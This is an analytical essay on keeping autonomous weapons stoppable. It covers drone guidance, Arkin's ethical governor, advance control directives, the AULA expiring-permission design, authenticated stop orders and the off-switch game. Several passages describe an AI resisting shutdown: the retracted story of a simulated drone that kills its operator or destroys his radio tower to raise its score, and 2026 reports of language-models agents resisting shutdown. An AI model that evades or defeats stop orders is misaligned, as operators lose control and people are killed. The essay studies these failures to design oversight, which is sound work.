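The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* lists the same 12 losses as Janes: seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and an An-12 transport. Estimates from outside Ukraine agree fairly well on 10 to 13 destroyed aircraft, and Kovalenko's minimum is close to that range. Sources disagree more about damage, which is harder to confirm by satellite when the warhead is small. Russia's defence ministry said it had repelled the attacks in three regions but conceded that several aircraft had caught fire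 in Murmansk and Irkutsk.

If the count of 12 is right, Ukraine destroyed about one aircraft for every ten drones it launched. This ratio does not show how well the software worked, because nobody has published separate results for the drones that lost their signal.

### Drones that search for targets themselves

With terminal guidance, a pilot still chooses the target. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia went further in February 2025 by deploying the V2U, a loitering munition. According to Just Security, the V2U can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert described similar Russian drones that flew in groups of two to six, with wings in different colours so they could recognise one another. The Institute for the Study of War relays a report that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of them a day in tests, and that they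 needed no operator to authorise the final strike.

These reports come from Ukrainians, who have an interest in how the world regards Russian weapons. Details such as the video processor and the size of the hard drive suggest that they had examined captured drones. Such parts can show what a drone can do, but not whether someone had already chosen its target on a particular flight.

CSIS's 2026 paper says that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that receives a goal and works out everything else on board, though Russia has come closest with the V2U. It later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. These statements seem to conflict, but they are easier to reconcile if they use different standards. A drone that flies to a set area and attacks the first vehicle it recognises falls short of end-to-end autonomy, but it is an autonomous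 weapon system under the Pentagon's definition, as radar-seeking loitering munitions have been for decades.

In May 2025 Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a "mother drone" that carries two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres and can find and strike targets autonomously. The Institute for the Study of War considered it unclear how autonomous the drone really was, because it was still being tested on the battlefield. CSIS reported in 2025 that the maker of ZIR was working towards a drone that can be assigned a zone, then find and destroy targets there without communication.

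In another test, people still chose the target, but they did so much longer before the attack. At the demonstration, which the Kyiv Independent attended, a reconnaissance drone photographed a parked car from every angle, and a cheap attack drone then used the pictures to find the same car. Rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes, but it eventually found its way back without the operators touching the controls. If such drones reach the front, a pilot could choose a target an hour before the drone arrives.

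CSIS wrote in 2025 that Ukraine keeps decisions to attack "squarely in the human domain" and that operators can override autonomous functions. But Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, so CSIS was describing military practice and intentions more than a rule a court could apply. An override also needs a working link, and terminal guidance is designed to work without one. The Kyiv Independent sees no chance that Ukraine will soon let long-range drones select their own targets, because those drones spend too long over Russian cities. Bondar told the newspaper that the software can tell a tank from a person, but cannot reliably tell a soldier from a civilian or a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one.

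Russia's public position is vaguer. In Geneva it has demanded that each state choose its own form of human control, which does not commit it to having a person approve every strike. The Russian developers of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone, say that operators determine its targets before it strikes autonomously. Unlike the reported behaviour of the V2U, this is close to Ukrainian terminal guidance.

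Most strikes in 2025 and 2026 still seem to have involved a human pilot. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million it built that year. By mid-2026 CSIS called target recognition and navigation aids routine in Ukraine but still described most unmanned systems as dependent on a continuous link to an operator.

An earlier dispute over Libya shows that a weapon's ability to attack without an operator is weak evidence that it did so in a particular attack. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that Libyan government forces had used weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone, against convoys and retreating fighters in 2020. The panel called them lethal autonomous weapons and said that their users had programmed them to attack without a data connection to an operator. It did not describe a specific attack in which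 a Kargu-2 had selected its own target, or say that one had killed anyone that way. Just Security reports that the manufacturer, STM, disputes that the weapon was fully autonomous and says that a human operator is meant to carry out precision strikes.

### What a drone should do when the link fails

Someone has to decide before the flight what the drone will do if it loses its radio link. ArduPilot, for example, has failsafe routines that users can configure. Each possible response depends on a guess about what the operator would want after contact is lost.

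| Response to a lost link | Assumption about the operator's last order | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Permission to attack ended with the link | A jammer can defeat every attack, and the drone may lead the enemy to its crew |
| Loiter | The order is suspended until contact resumes | The battery may run out first |
| Self-destruct | The order has ended, and losing the drone is better than letting the enemy capture it | The explosion may hurt people below |
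| Continue against the chosen target | The order still applies to this object | Nobody can correct a mistake or react to a change |
| Search for another target | The order covered a whole class of objects | The drone may attack something no person has looked at |

CSIS notes that long-range drones often self-destruct a certain time after launch to keep their technology out of Russian hands. This also ends the mission, although that is not its purpose.

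The drone cannot determine why the pilot's signal has stopped. A jammer may have cut off a pilot who wanted the attack to continue, or one who was about to cancel it. If the drone continues regardless, the pilot's stop order fails where jamming is heaviest.

The age of the last order is a reasonable basis for deciding what a drone should do when it loses the link. If the link fails ten seconds before impact, the pilot has just seen the target, and little is likely to have changed. The pilot is in roughly the same position as a gunner who has just fired a shell. Continuing the attack is harder to defend when the link fails two minutes before impact, and harder still when the target was chosen from photographs taken an hour earlier.

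A designer could therefore let the drone continue only if it is locked on and less than, say, 15 seconds from impact. At 30 metres a second, that covers the last 450 metres, enough to defeat a jammer with a radius of 300 metres. A drone that lost its link further out would have to turn back or come down somewhere empty. Russia's long-range jammers would stop some attacks that the current software completes. An army short of soldiers and drones is therefore unlikely to accept such a limit voluntarily, except perhaps near towns.

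The difference between continuing an attack and searching for a target can also disappear in flight. Suppose a pilot locks on to a truck and loses the link, and the truck drives into a wood. Three trucks of the same model come out on the other side. Software that follows only the original patch of pixels will probably lose the target and crash. Software that recognises trucks can lock on again, but it could choose one of the two trucks that the pilot never selected. Makers advertise the ability to hold a target through shadows and trees as an improvement in accuracy, but when several similar objects are present, it can turn an order to attack one truck into an order to attack any truck of that type.

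## Software that checks orders before it permits fire

A drone that loses its radio link follows the rules loaded into it beforehand. Some researchers want those rules to include the law of war and the commander's orders, in a form that software can check just before each shot. The best-known design is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed between 2007 and 2009 with support from the US Army Research Office. It blocks an attack if even one prohibition applies, no matter how many reasons there are to fire, so a stop order could be added as another prohibition. Two later proposals, from 2023 and November 2026, deal with who signs a weapon's orders in advance and when those orders expire.

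### How the ethical governor decides

The governor takes its name from the device that keeps a steam engine at a safe speed. It sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. When that software proposes an attack, the governor checks it against two sets of rules. Prohibitions describe attacks the robot must not make, and come from the law of war or the rules of engagement. Obligations describe attacks that the rules of engagement require for the mission.

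The procedure runs only while someone has authorised lethal force, military necessity exists and somebody has assumed responsibility. For each proposed attack, it then goes through four tests:

1. Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty? Planners set the minimum before the mission. If the figure is too low, the robot does not fire, but it may try to get a better look.
2. Does any prohibition apply? If one does, the robot does not fire. It reports the reason and looks for another plan. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, it tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.
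3. Does at least one obligation apply? If none does, the robot does not fire and continues its mission.
4. Is there a weapon and an aim point that keep the expected civilian harm within the limit for this target? If not, the robot does not fire.

As a formula, the rule is:

Fire = A and (c ≥ t) and not (P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₘ) and (O₁ or O₂ or … or Oₙ) and H

A stands for the three standing conditions, c for the robot's certainty about the target, and t for the minimum certainty required. Each P is true if its prohibition applies, each O is true if its obligation applies, and H is true if the harm stays within the limit. If any P is true, the whole expression is false, however many O's are true.

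The rule is stricter than the law in one way. A human crew may attack a lawful target that its orders merely allow, but the governor permits an attack only if a rule calls for it. If such a rule applies and nothing forbids the attack, the governor lets it go ahead. A gunner might let a lone enemy driver escape because killing him seems pointless, but a robot whose rules called for the attack would spare him only if a written prohibition covered him.

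### Forbidding fire and forcing it

Arkin's design makes it easier to forbid fire than to force it. One active prohibition stops an attack. An operator who wanted to force an attack would have to remove every prohibition that applied, and the attack would still have to pass the other tests.

Each rule has a switch that shows whether it is active and that operators can use to override it. The governor keeps the rules of engagement for a particular mission in short-term memory and the law of war in a separate long-term memory, where changes need "two-key permission", which normally involves two people. One operator might therefore set aside a rule about mission boundaries, but would need a second key to remove the protection of hospitals. A stop order would belong in short-term memory, since it concerns only the current mission.

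Arkin paired the governor with a responsibility advisor. The abstract of his 2007 report, quoted in FoAM's *robot ethics*, describes the advisor as a way to tell operators who bears the ultimate responsibility for deploying the robot. The rules include plain-language descriptions so that an operator can read what the robot may and may not do before accepting responsibility. The science and technology writer Paul Hyman reports that the system would also send a message to military lawyers for review after an action. Arkin hoped this would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks. The message could deter an operator who expects to face an inquiry, but it would come too late to prevent the attack under review.

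### What the simulations tested

Arkin's group built a prototype and ran it in MissionLab, the university's software for simulating robot missions. In two of the scenarios, an unmanned aircraft carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. It had permission to attack enemy troops and vehicles inside two marked zones. The control software proposed an attack on every enemy it identified, so only the governor could prevent a strike.

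In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. They were inside a permitted zone and the aircraft had identified them confidently. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark and the rules prohibited attacking any target near one.

In the other, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a crowded apartment block and a parked taxi. No prohibition applied to the convoy itself, and an obligation required the aircraft to attack convoys. The governor tried different release points for a GBU-12, rejected those that would damage the hospital or the apartment block, and chose one that might kill the people in the taxi.

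The software accepted the risk to the taxi because somebody had rated the military necessity of the target at 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, which allowed low civilian harm. A rating of 1 allowed none, so the software would have had to reject that bomb and try a weaker weapon. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and moves to a less effective one only if the civilian harm is too great. It gave the bomb a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and the Hellfire 20 per cent, but the Hellfire endangered civilians only within 20 feet. Because the bomb passed the test, the software never evaluated the Hellfire. Arkin's group had made up all these values for the demonstration.

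The two results also show how a legal rule can change when a programmer writes it as a condition. The law protects cultural property from attack, but it does not generally protect soldiers near it. The prototype's broader prohibition protected the soldiers too. Its narrower hospital rule prohibited damage to the building but allowed an attack nearby. The governor applied both rules correctly when it blocked an attack on a group of soldiers at a funeral and approved a bomb close to a hospital.

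These scenarios began with targets the aircraft had already identified correctly, so they tested the governor's reasoning but not the aircraft's sensors. No enemy tried to deceive the aircraft, and no officer ordered it to stop. Arkin's group called accurate identification in battle a major assumption of the research. In *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes the 2007 report, which describes its first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

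The project's final report was Arkin's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009). Arkin told Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon would use the design. He said researchers hand in their work and get "little or no feedback", though the department kept talking to him.

### The stop order at the depot

At the depot, the brigade commander's list supplies the obligation and the officer's order supplies a prohibition. The governor's tests for item 18 then come out as follows:

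| Test | Before the stop order | After the stop order |
|---|---|---|
| Are authorisation, necessity and responsibility in place? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the identification certain enough? | Yes | Yes |
| Does any prohibition apply? | No | Yes, the stop order |
| Does any obligation apply? | Yes, item 18 is on the list | Yes, item 18 is still on the list |
| Is the expected civilian harm within the limit? | Yes | Yes |
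| Result | Fire | Do not fire |

The officer doesn't have to show that the truck is a bad target or get the commander to change her list. The obligation to destroy item 18 still exists, but it has no effect while the prohibition is active.

The programmers still have to decide whether the prohibition covers only item 18 or everything on the list. Headquarters could also withdraw the authorisation for lethal force, which would end the procedure for all targets at once.

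Lifting the prohibition on firing is more dangerous than imposing it. Item 18 is still on the list, so the vehicle could fire as soon as somebody lifted the prohibition, much as a Patriot battery fired in 2003 when an officer made its launchers ready. A careful designer would therefore let many people impose the prohibition but few lift it.

The governor repeats its tests each time the control software proposes an attack, so an order that arrives between items 17 and 18 takes effect before the next shot.

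A different design could assign a penalty for disobeying a stop order and weigh it against the value of the mission. Suppose the vehicle counts 10 points for destroying a truck and subtracts 6 for disobeying an order to stop. Firing still earns 4 points, so it fires. If the programmers raise the penalty to 50, the vehicle will spare the truck but still fire on a rocket launcher worth 80 points. A sufficiently valuable target can outweigh any fixed penalty. The officer also cannot know whether his order will work unless he knows how the vehicle has valued the target, and he may be giving the order because he thinks the vehicle has misjudged the situation. A programmer may set these values, or the system may learn to value its mission during training.

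The best argument for weighing stop orders against other goals is that some of these orders are mistakes that expose friendly soldiers to attack. But a designer can handle that risk with a specific exception, such as permission to fire at a launcher that is already shooting at friendly troops. The commander can read the exception and accept or reject it before the mission, which is harder to do with a table of point values. Arkin's governor also weighs civilian harm against military necessity, but only after it has checked the prohibitions, so high military necessity cannot override a prohibition.

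### Hostile intent and wrong labels

Many rules of engagement depend on what people intend to do. American forces may fire on someone who shows "hostile intent", which roughly means a threat to use force imminently. A camera can record a man running towards a checkpoint with a long object in his hands, but the image does not show whether he is attacking, running away from something or carrying a pipe. A programmer can replace hostile intent with signs that a sensor can measure, such as speed, distance and the shape of the object, but the robot then follows a substitute for the rule. The governor's second test has the same problem, since it requires the robot to recognise that a person has surrendered.

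Arkin offers a partial answer to the problem of judging intent. Human soldiers often kill civilians because they believe they are defending themselves, but a robot has no life to protect. Its designers can program it to put civilian lives above its own survival, so it can wait until someone actually fires. This works well for an unmanned vehicle on its own, which then hardly needs to judge intent. It works less well for a robot that guards people, because they may die while it waits. Arkin argues that armies must build robots this way if the robots are to be ethical, but he concedes that nobody can guarantee they will. An army may prefer that an expensive vehicle shoot first rather than risk losing it.

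A correct rule also gives the wrong result if the robot has misidentified the target. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes a sensor that identifies cardboard cut-outs of wheels as an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence. In fog, the same software might classify every vehicle as a truck. If the depot vehicle labels an ambulance as a truck, its stored prohibition on attacking ambulances never applies.

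Arkin's group relies on the certainty threshold here. A robot that is unsure can move closer, look from another angle or draw on intelligence from the military network, and the group believed that accurate identification would eventually be possible. The trucks at the depot are parked, so the vehicle can easily take a second look. But even with accurate confidence figures, a threshold leaves some risk of error. If the vehicle is exactly 95 per cent sure of each of the 23 remaining items, and the errors are independent, the chance that it has misidentified at least one is 1 − 0.95²³, or about 69 per cent. The figures may be of very little use against decoys, because an enemy can design a decoy to produce high confidence.

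Arkin argues that a robot could behave better in battle than human soldiers, who get frightened, angry and tired. He doesn't claim that it would behave perfectly. Comparing the robot with human soldiers is the right way to decide whether to use it, but the simulations did not include any soldiers, so they provide no evidence for his claim.

### Advance control directives

Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, focuses more on the people who write the rules. She proposes an advance control directive, a document that governs an autonomous system during a set period when humans cannot intervene. They may be unable to intervene because the system acts too fast, because it works so slowly that its operators stop paying attention, or because it is out of contact.

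The model is the advance care directive, in which patients record which medical treatments they want if they become unable to decide. A directive carries more weight if the patient understood the options and discussed them properly with doctors. Devitt applies the same test to commanders. A commander who signed after receiving misleading or incomplete information did not really make the decision and cannot bear full moral responsibility for it. An officer who approved 40 targets in a minute because a computer suggested them would probably fail this test.

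A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and people with operational experience. They would simulate the system in many situations at a speed that humans can follow, slowing the simulation for a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds or speeding it up for an underwater drone that does almost nothing for weeks. The directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the conditions in which it may operate, the permitted missions, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also require records for later review.

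The commander in charge of preparing the directive signs it. Devitt suggests that, as a general rule, the higher commander should also understand the directive and accept ultimate responsibility for using the system. She wants to connect each action to particular people because it could otherwise be unclear who in a large planning team is responsible.

Devitt doesn't give a procedure for revoking a directive, and the medical comparison is weakest here. A patient's directive takes effect because the patient can no longer decide, but a commander who has lost contact with a vehicle still can. If she changes her mind, she can't send the vehicle new orders, and it continues to follow a directive she no longer supports.

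Devitt herself warns that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness develops in ways that nobody planned for. War is at least as unpredictable. She answers that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions for which planning is realistic. That is plausible for one of her examples, a robot looking for trapped miners in a tunnel, but harder to believe of a vehicle that attacks trucks at a depot where civilians may arrive at any time. Devitt argues that if a use of autonomous weapons is justified, the people responsible should have to write down why. She does not recommend any particular weapon.

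### Permissions that expire

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a technical system for enforcing such documents. The system, called Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), is meant for AI systems in general, including ones that make bank payments. It registers each AI system under a person or organisation that is legally responsible for it, and attaches legal documents with clauses that a computer can execute.

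For a military system, the documents can include the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan. A planner writes the plan in the usual format and pairs its paragraphs with rules that state a condition and what the system may or must not do. Before the system takes any action, software called a legal interlock checks the action against these rules. It can allow the action, refuse it, send it to a central system for a decision or refer it to a named human.

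Writing the commander's intent into clauses would give it some effect on a machine, but only in situations the planners had foreseen. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that anything the clauses leave out remains unrestricted.

The plan can require several officers to consent to certain kinds of engagement. Each officer's system holds part of a cryptographic credential, and the engagement goes ahead only when enough systems supply their parts. If the plan requires both a commander and a legal officer, either can block the attack by withholding consent. If it requires any two of three officers, a single refusal cannot block the attack. In general, if k of n officers must agree, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to block an attack. An army that wants every officer to have a veto must require all of them to consent.

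More checks help only if they fail for different reasons. If two officers each miss 10 per cent of mistakes independently, only 1 per cent of mistakes get past both. If both are looking at the same wrong label, the figure could be close to 10 per cent. For this reason, Blycha and colleagues recommend that the checks use different mechanisms, AI models and organisations.

They also expect a component to learn how the responsible person decides difficult cases. It could block an action, narrow the system's authority or require another approval, but it could not authorise anything that the documents forbid. This resembles the governor's rule that a prohibition overrides an obligation. A faulty component might fail to stop a bad attack or stop a good one, but it could not widen the weapon's authority.

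A responsible commander can revoke the system's authority, and a breach of the documents or an unauthorised change to the software can also trigger revocation. When the revocation reaches a drone or vehicle, a chip turns it into a hardware stop. Revoking the authority of the system that directs a swarm also ends the authority of every drone below it. The records show when the authority ended and when the machine stopped. If the depot vehicle destroyed more items after the order, investigators could use those times to tell whether the order arrived late or the vehicle failed to act on it.

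Blycha and colleagues use a hypothetical search and rescue drone to explain what happens when a machine loses contact. Before launch, the drone receives four clauses that its chip can apply on its own. When it loses its link in the mountains, it keeps testing each manoeuvre against those clauses. If someone revokes the mission while the link is down, the drone stops when the link returns and it receives the revocation. If the link doesn't return, the drone's authority ends at the limits set in the plan. For a weapon, those limits would cover the area, the period and the types of target.

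The two proposals compare as follows:

| | Advance control directive | Autonomy Under Law Architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs? | The commander who prepares it; as a general rule, a higher commander also accepts ultimate responsibility | The officer who approves the mission plan; some engagements also need the consent of several officers |
| Who can revoke it? | No procedure given | The responsible commander or another authority with power over the system; some breaches also trigger revocation |
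| What happens without contact? | The system follows the directive for the set period and keeps records for the commander | A chip applies the clauses on board; authority lapses at preset limits, and a revocation waits for the link |

A preset time limit may expire much too late. Suppose the officer's order reaches headquarters at noon and headquarters revokes the mission, but jamming keeps the revocation from reaching the vehicle. If the plan expires at 6 p.m. and the vehicle destroys an item every ten minutes, it will destroy the remaining 23 before 4 p.m., even though the revocation is legally valid.

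AULA also offers a stricter clause, which requires the system to make contact at set intervals and ends its authority if contact is overdue. If the limit were 15 minutes after the last contact, the vehicle could destroy at most two more items after the noon order. The clause resembles the 1907 rule for drifting mines. Jamming could also end the mission by blocking contact, so the interval has to depend on how badly the army needs the mission to continue.

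AULA is still mostly a design. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations that compare AI systems with and without it, but have not published the results. They leave its application to lethal weapons to a later paper, and say that the commander and the legal officer must still judge whether a target is lawful and the harm proportionate. They also have not finished analysing how an attacker might defeat the system, which matters a great deal for a weapon that takes orders by radio.

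### How a weapon can recognise a genuine stop order

An enemy with a radio can disable a weapon that obeys every stop order. Requiring proof of identity guards against this, but the weapon may then ignore a real officer who has lost his code, picked up someone else's radio or come from an allied army. Better equipment can reduce both errors, but the weapon still needs a rule for orders that arrive without proof.

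A digital signature is the usual form of proof. The officer's radio uses a secret key to sign the order, and the vehicle uses a matching public key to check the signature. The order also needs a time or a serial number, because an enemy could otherwise record a genuine stop order on Monday and transmit it again on Tuesday. The signature shows that the sender had the key, but not that he is the officer who should have it or that he has authority over this vehicle.

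Blycha and colleagues address the second gap by recording what each credential allows its holder to do. They also want systems to check one another's credentials before they interact, in case an enemy system poses as a friendly one. If the enemy captures a device, its owners can revoke its credentials, and special hardware can prevent anyone from copying the key to another machine. But a vehicle that is out of contact with headquarters might not learn of the revocation, and could then accept a signed order from a captured radio nearby until the credential expires. Short expiry times limit this danger but make it more likely that a real officer's credential will have run out when he needs it.

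Whether the software should obey an order that lacks proof depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let q be the probability that such an order is false, H the harm from ignoring a genuine order, and D the harm from obeying a false one. Obeying is the better choice if (1 − q) × H is greater than q × D, or equivalently, if q is less than H ÷ (H + D).

At the depot, obeying a false order to stop causes a short delay, while ignoring a genuine one might kill someone. If the harm from ignoring a genuine order (H) is 10 and the harm from obeying a false one (D) is 1, the vehicle should obey unless the chance that the order is false is above about 91 per cent. For a ship under missile attack, obeying a false order to stop could be disastrous. If H is still 10 but D is 100, the ship's weapons should obey only if that chance is below about 9 per cent. These values are invented, but they show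 why a military could reasonably use different rules for the two weapons.

People should make this calculation when they write the rule. If the vehicle made it each time an order arrived, it would again be weighing stop orders against its mission. People also have to expect that once the enemy learns that a weapon obeys orders without proof, he will send more of them, and q will rise.

A compromise is to let an unproven stop order cause only a short pause. Suppose each one makes the vehicle hold fire for two minutes, and the vehicle accepts no more than three an hour. An enemy could then delay it by at most six minutes an hour. The officer at the fence, who has a radio but no code, could protect item 18 for two minutes while he called someone who had one. A signed order would stop the vehicle until an authorised person lifted the prohibition, and an order to resume would always need proof.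 However, if the enemy had already used up the three pauses, the officer's order would have no effect.

Signatures also do nothing against jamming, so an enemy who cannot forge a stop order may still be able to block a genuine one.

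## The drone that attacks its operator: a thought experiment and the theory behind it

A machine designed to maximize a score may score higher by ignoring a stop order, and higher still by preventing the order from reaching it. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel illustrated the second danger with a story about a drone that killed its own operator. The story was a thought experiment, though many people took it for the result of a simulation, so it is not evidence of what any drone has done. The theory behind it is more solid. Researchers had already worked out when a machine has an incentive to resist a stop order, and had proposed ways to remove that incentive.

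### The colonel's story and the correction

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. According to Robinson and Bridgewater (2023), in the Society's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, he described a simulated test in which a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final "go/no go". Training had rewarded the drone for destroying sites. When the operator sometimes refused permission, the drone killed him, because "it got its points by killing that threat". The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried his orders.

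Hamilton had said "we were training it", which made it sound like an Air Force project. The story spread on social media, and some outlets reported it as fact. Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue*, for example, called it a test. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) quotes the correction that the Society added on June 2, in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated", according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A “Thought Experiment”*. Navy Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) reported that an Air Force spokeswoman also denied that any such simulation had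 taken place.

Hamilton withdrew the claim himself, and Full Fact found no evidence that the events had occurred as he first described them. Full Fact also could not find out where the thought experiment came from. It is fair not to rely on the denial alone, because headquarters press officers might not know about an obscure virtual test at Hamilton's base in Florida, as The War Zone pointed out.

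The story therefore can't show that a drone has attacked its operator, even in a simulation, or how likely such an attack would be. It also can't show that deducting points for one kind of sabotage leads to another, since nobody trained anything. Hamilton still maintained that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment "to realize that this is a plausible outcome" (Defense One, *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’*, 2023). Whether the outcome is plausible depends on the drone's design.

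### How a stop order costs points

Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys. It finds ten sites, and the operator forbids it to attack three of them. The drone scores 70 if it obeys and 100 if it kills the operator and then destroys all ten sites.

The designers could deduct 20 points for killing the operator, but the drone would still score 80. A deduction of 50 would make obedience the better choice, but destroying the communication tower would carry no penalty and bring the score back to 100. If they penalised that too, the drone could fly behind a hill where the radio signal does not reach. The designers would have to think of every such workaround in advance. The 50-point deduction could also be too small for a larger mission, since disobedience gains 300 points with 100 sites and 30 refusals.

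The drone in this example attacks its operator because the operator's refusals lower its score and removing the operator raises it. The drone feels no anger or fear and has no instinct to survive.

But the example works only if the drone may fire unless its operator says "no go", because killing him then removes the refusals. If the drone needed a "go" before each attack, killing him would leave it unable to fire, and it would score nothing. Patriot's automatic and semi-automatic modes differ in the same way. Hamilton's "final go/no go" suggests that the drone needed permission, yet it behaved as if it didn't. The War Zone asked whether the drone could rewrite its own limits, and why its designers would only deduct points for an attack on friendly forces when they could block it outright. Because the scenario was a thought experiment, there is no technical record to check for answers.

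### Which weapons could have this incentive

The incentive arises only if software chooses actions by their expected score, some of those actions affect the operator or the radio link, and the software can find out that they raise the score. A sea mine, a Harpy and an Aegis doctrine statement meet none of these conditions, because each triggers an attack when a sensor reading fits a rule. A drone that follows a truck in its camera image after losing its link doesn't calculate what would happen if its pilot were dead. Such weapons may well fail to stop because of a missing receiver, a jammed link or a bad rule, but changing a reward would not fix any of these.

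Machine learning does not create the incentive by itself either. Engineers can train software to recognise trucks by rewarding correct labels and leave the decision to fire to a fixed rule or a person. The problem is more likely with reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and repeats those that earn more reward. In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* (2023), Paul Scharre says that such software often does surprising things, usually because it takes its directions literally or finds a flaw in the reward, and rarely because it has understood its situation and turned on its controller. His example is a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris just before it lost.

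A drone that learned purely by trial and error could learn to attack its operator only if it first hit the operator in training, perhaps by accident, and then scored better. It could not learn this if the simulation did not include the operator as something it could hit. A drone that planned ahead using a model of its surroundings could find the same strategy without having tried it.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who set up the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that the story could not have happened as described, and that the review process under Directive 3000.09 "would have caught anything like this". But testers can catch this behaviour only if the simulation makes it possible, which means including operators, their refusals and radio towers. Thought experiments like Hamilton's help testers decide what to include.

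In 2026 AI developers and outside investigators reported several cases in which AI agents, mostly built on language models, went beyond what people had authorised them to do. Those agents had general tools and many possible ways to finish a task, so the cases are very weak evidence about a weapon with fixed firing rules. They are more relevant to a future weapon, or a command system, that plans its actions with a similar model. Exceeding a limit is also different from resisting a stop order. A 2026 paper by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, cited in *ShutdownMod* (2026), is closer to Hamilton's story, since its title states that incomplete tasks "induce shutdown resistance" in some of the leading language models.

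### The off-switch game

Penalties leave the incentive in place and are meant to outweigh it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a way to give a machine a positive reason to let people stop it. In their model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth 0.

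Suppose the robot is about to destroy an item. There is a 95 per cent chance that this is right, which is worth 10 to the human, and a 5 per cent chance that it is a serious mistake, which is worth −100.

- Acting at once is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.
- Waiting for a human who never errs is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5, because the human allows every good attack and stops every bad one.

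The robot gains 5 by leaving the switch alone. It waits because it will learn something about the item from the human's choice, not because anyone has ordered it to wait or threatened it with a penalty.

Human mistakes reduce this gain. Suppose the human wrongly stops a fraction e of good attacks and lets through the same fraction of bad ones. Good attacks then contribute 9.5 × (1 − e) and bad attacks contribute −5 × e, so waiting is worth 9.5 − 14.5e.

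| Human error rate | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5 | 4.5 | Wait |
| 10% | 8.05 | 4.5 | Wait |
| 20% | 6.6 | 4.5 | Wait |
| 30% | 5.15 | 4.5 | Wait |
| 40% | 3.7 | 4.5 | Act |

The two choices are equal when e is 5 ÷ 14.5, or about 34 per cent, so waiting can be better even if the human errs often. This threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident. If the robot puts the chance of a mistake at 1 per cent, waiting is better only while e is below about 9 per cent. If it is certain that its list is right, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10 × (1 − e), so any human error makes waiting worse.

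Hamilton's drone resembles the robot that is certain of its objective. Its score rises by the same amount for every site it attacks, including those the operator wanted to spare. A refusal is therefore no evidence that an attack would earn fewer points, and obeying it only means missing out on those points.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a more realistic human, who errs less often when more is at stake. In one version of their formula, he would wrongly stop 27 per cent of the good attacks in this example but almost never allow a bad one. Waiting would be worth about 6.9, compared with 5.6 if he also let 27 per cent of the bad attacks through. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any pattern of belief and human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

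If the human's choices had nothing to do with the merits of the attack, the robot would have no reason to wait for them. Someone who stopped half of all attacks at random would reduce the value from 4.5 to 2.25. A machine should sometimes ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch.

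### Where the argument for deference fails

The calculation uses the robot's estimates, which may be wrong. Suppose an officer errs 5 per cent of the time but the robot has learned to expect 40 per cent. Waiting would be worth about 8.8, but the robot puts it at 3.7 and acts. Overconfidence about the target can also lead it to act when it should wait. *The Veto Variable* (2026) objects more generally that such deference lasts only as long as the machine's confidence is well calibrated.

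A designer might respond by setting the robot's confidence in its own judgment lower than the evidence justifies. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. An army would notice the loss of usefulness immediately, because attacks would come late or never, but it would see the benefit only when something had gone badly wrong.

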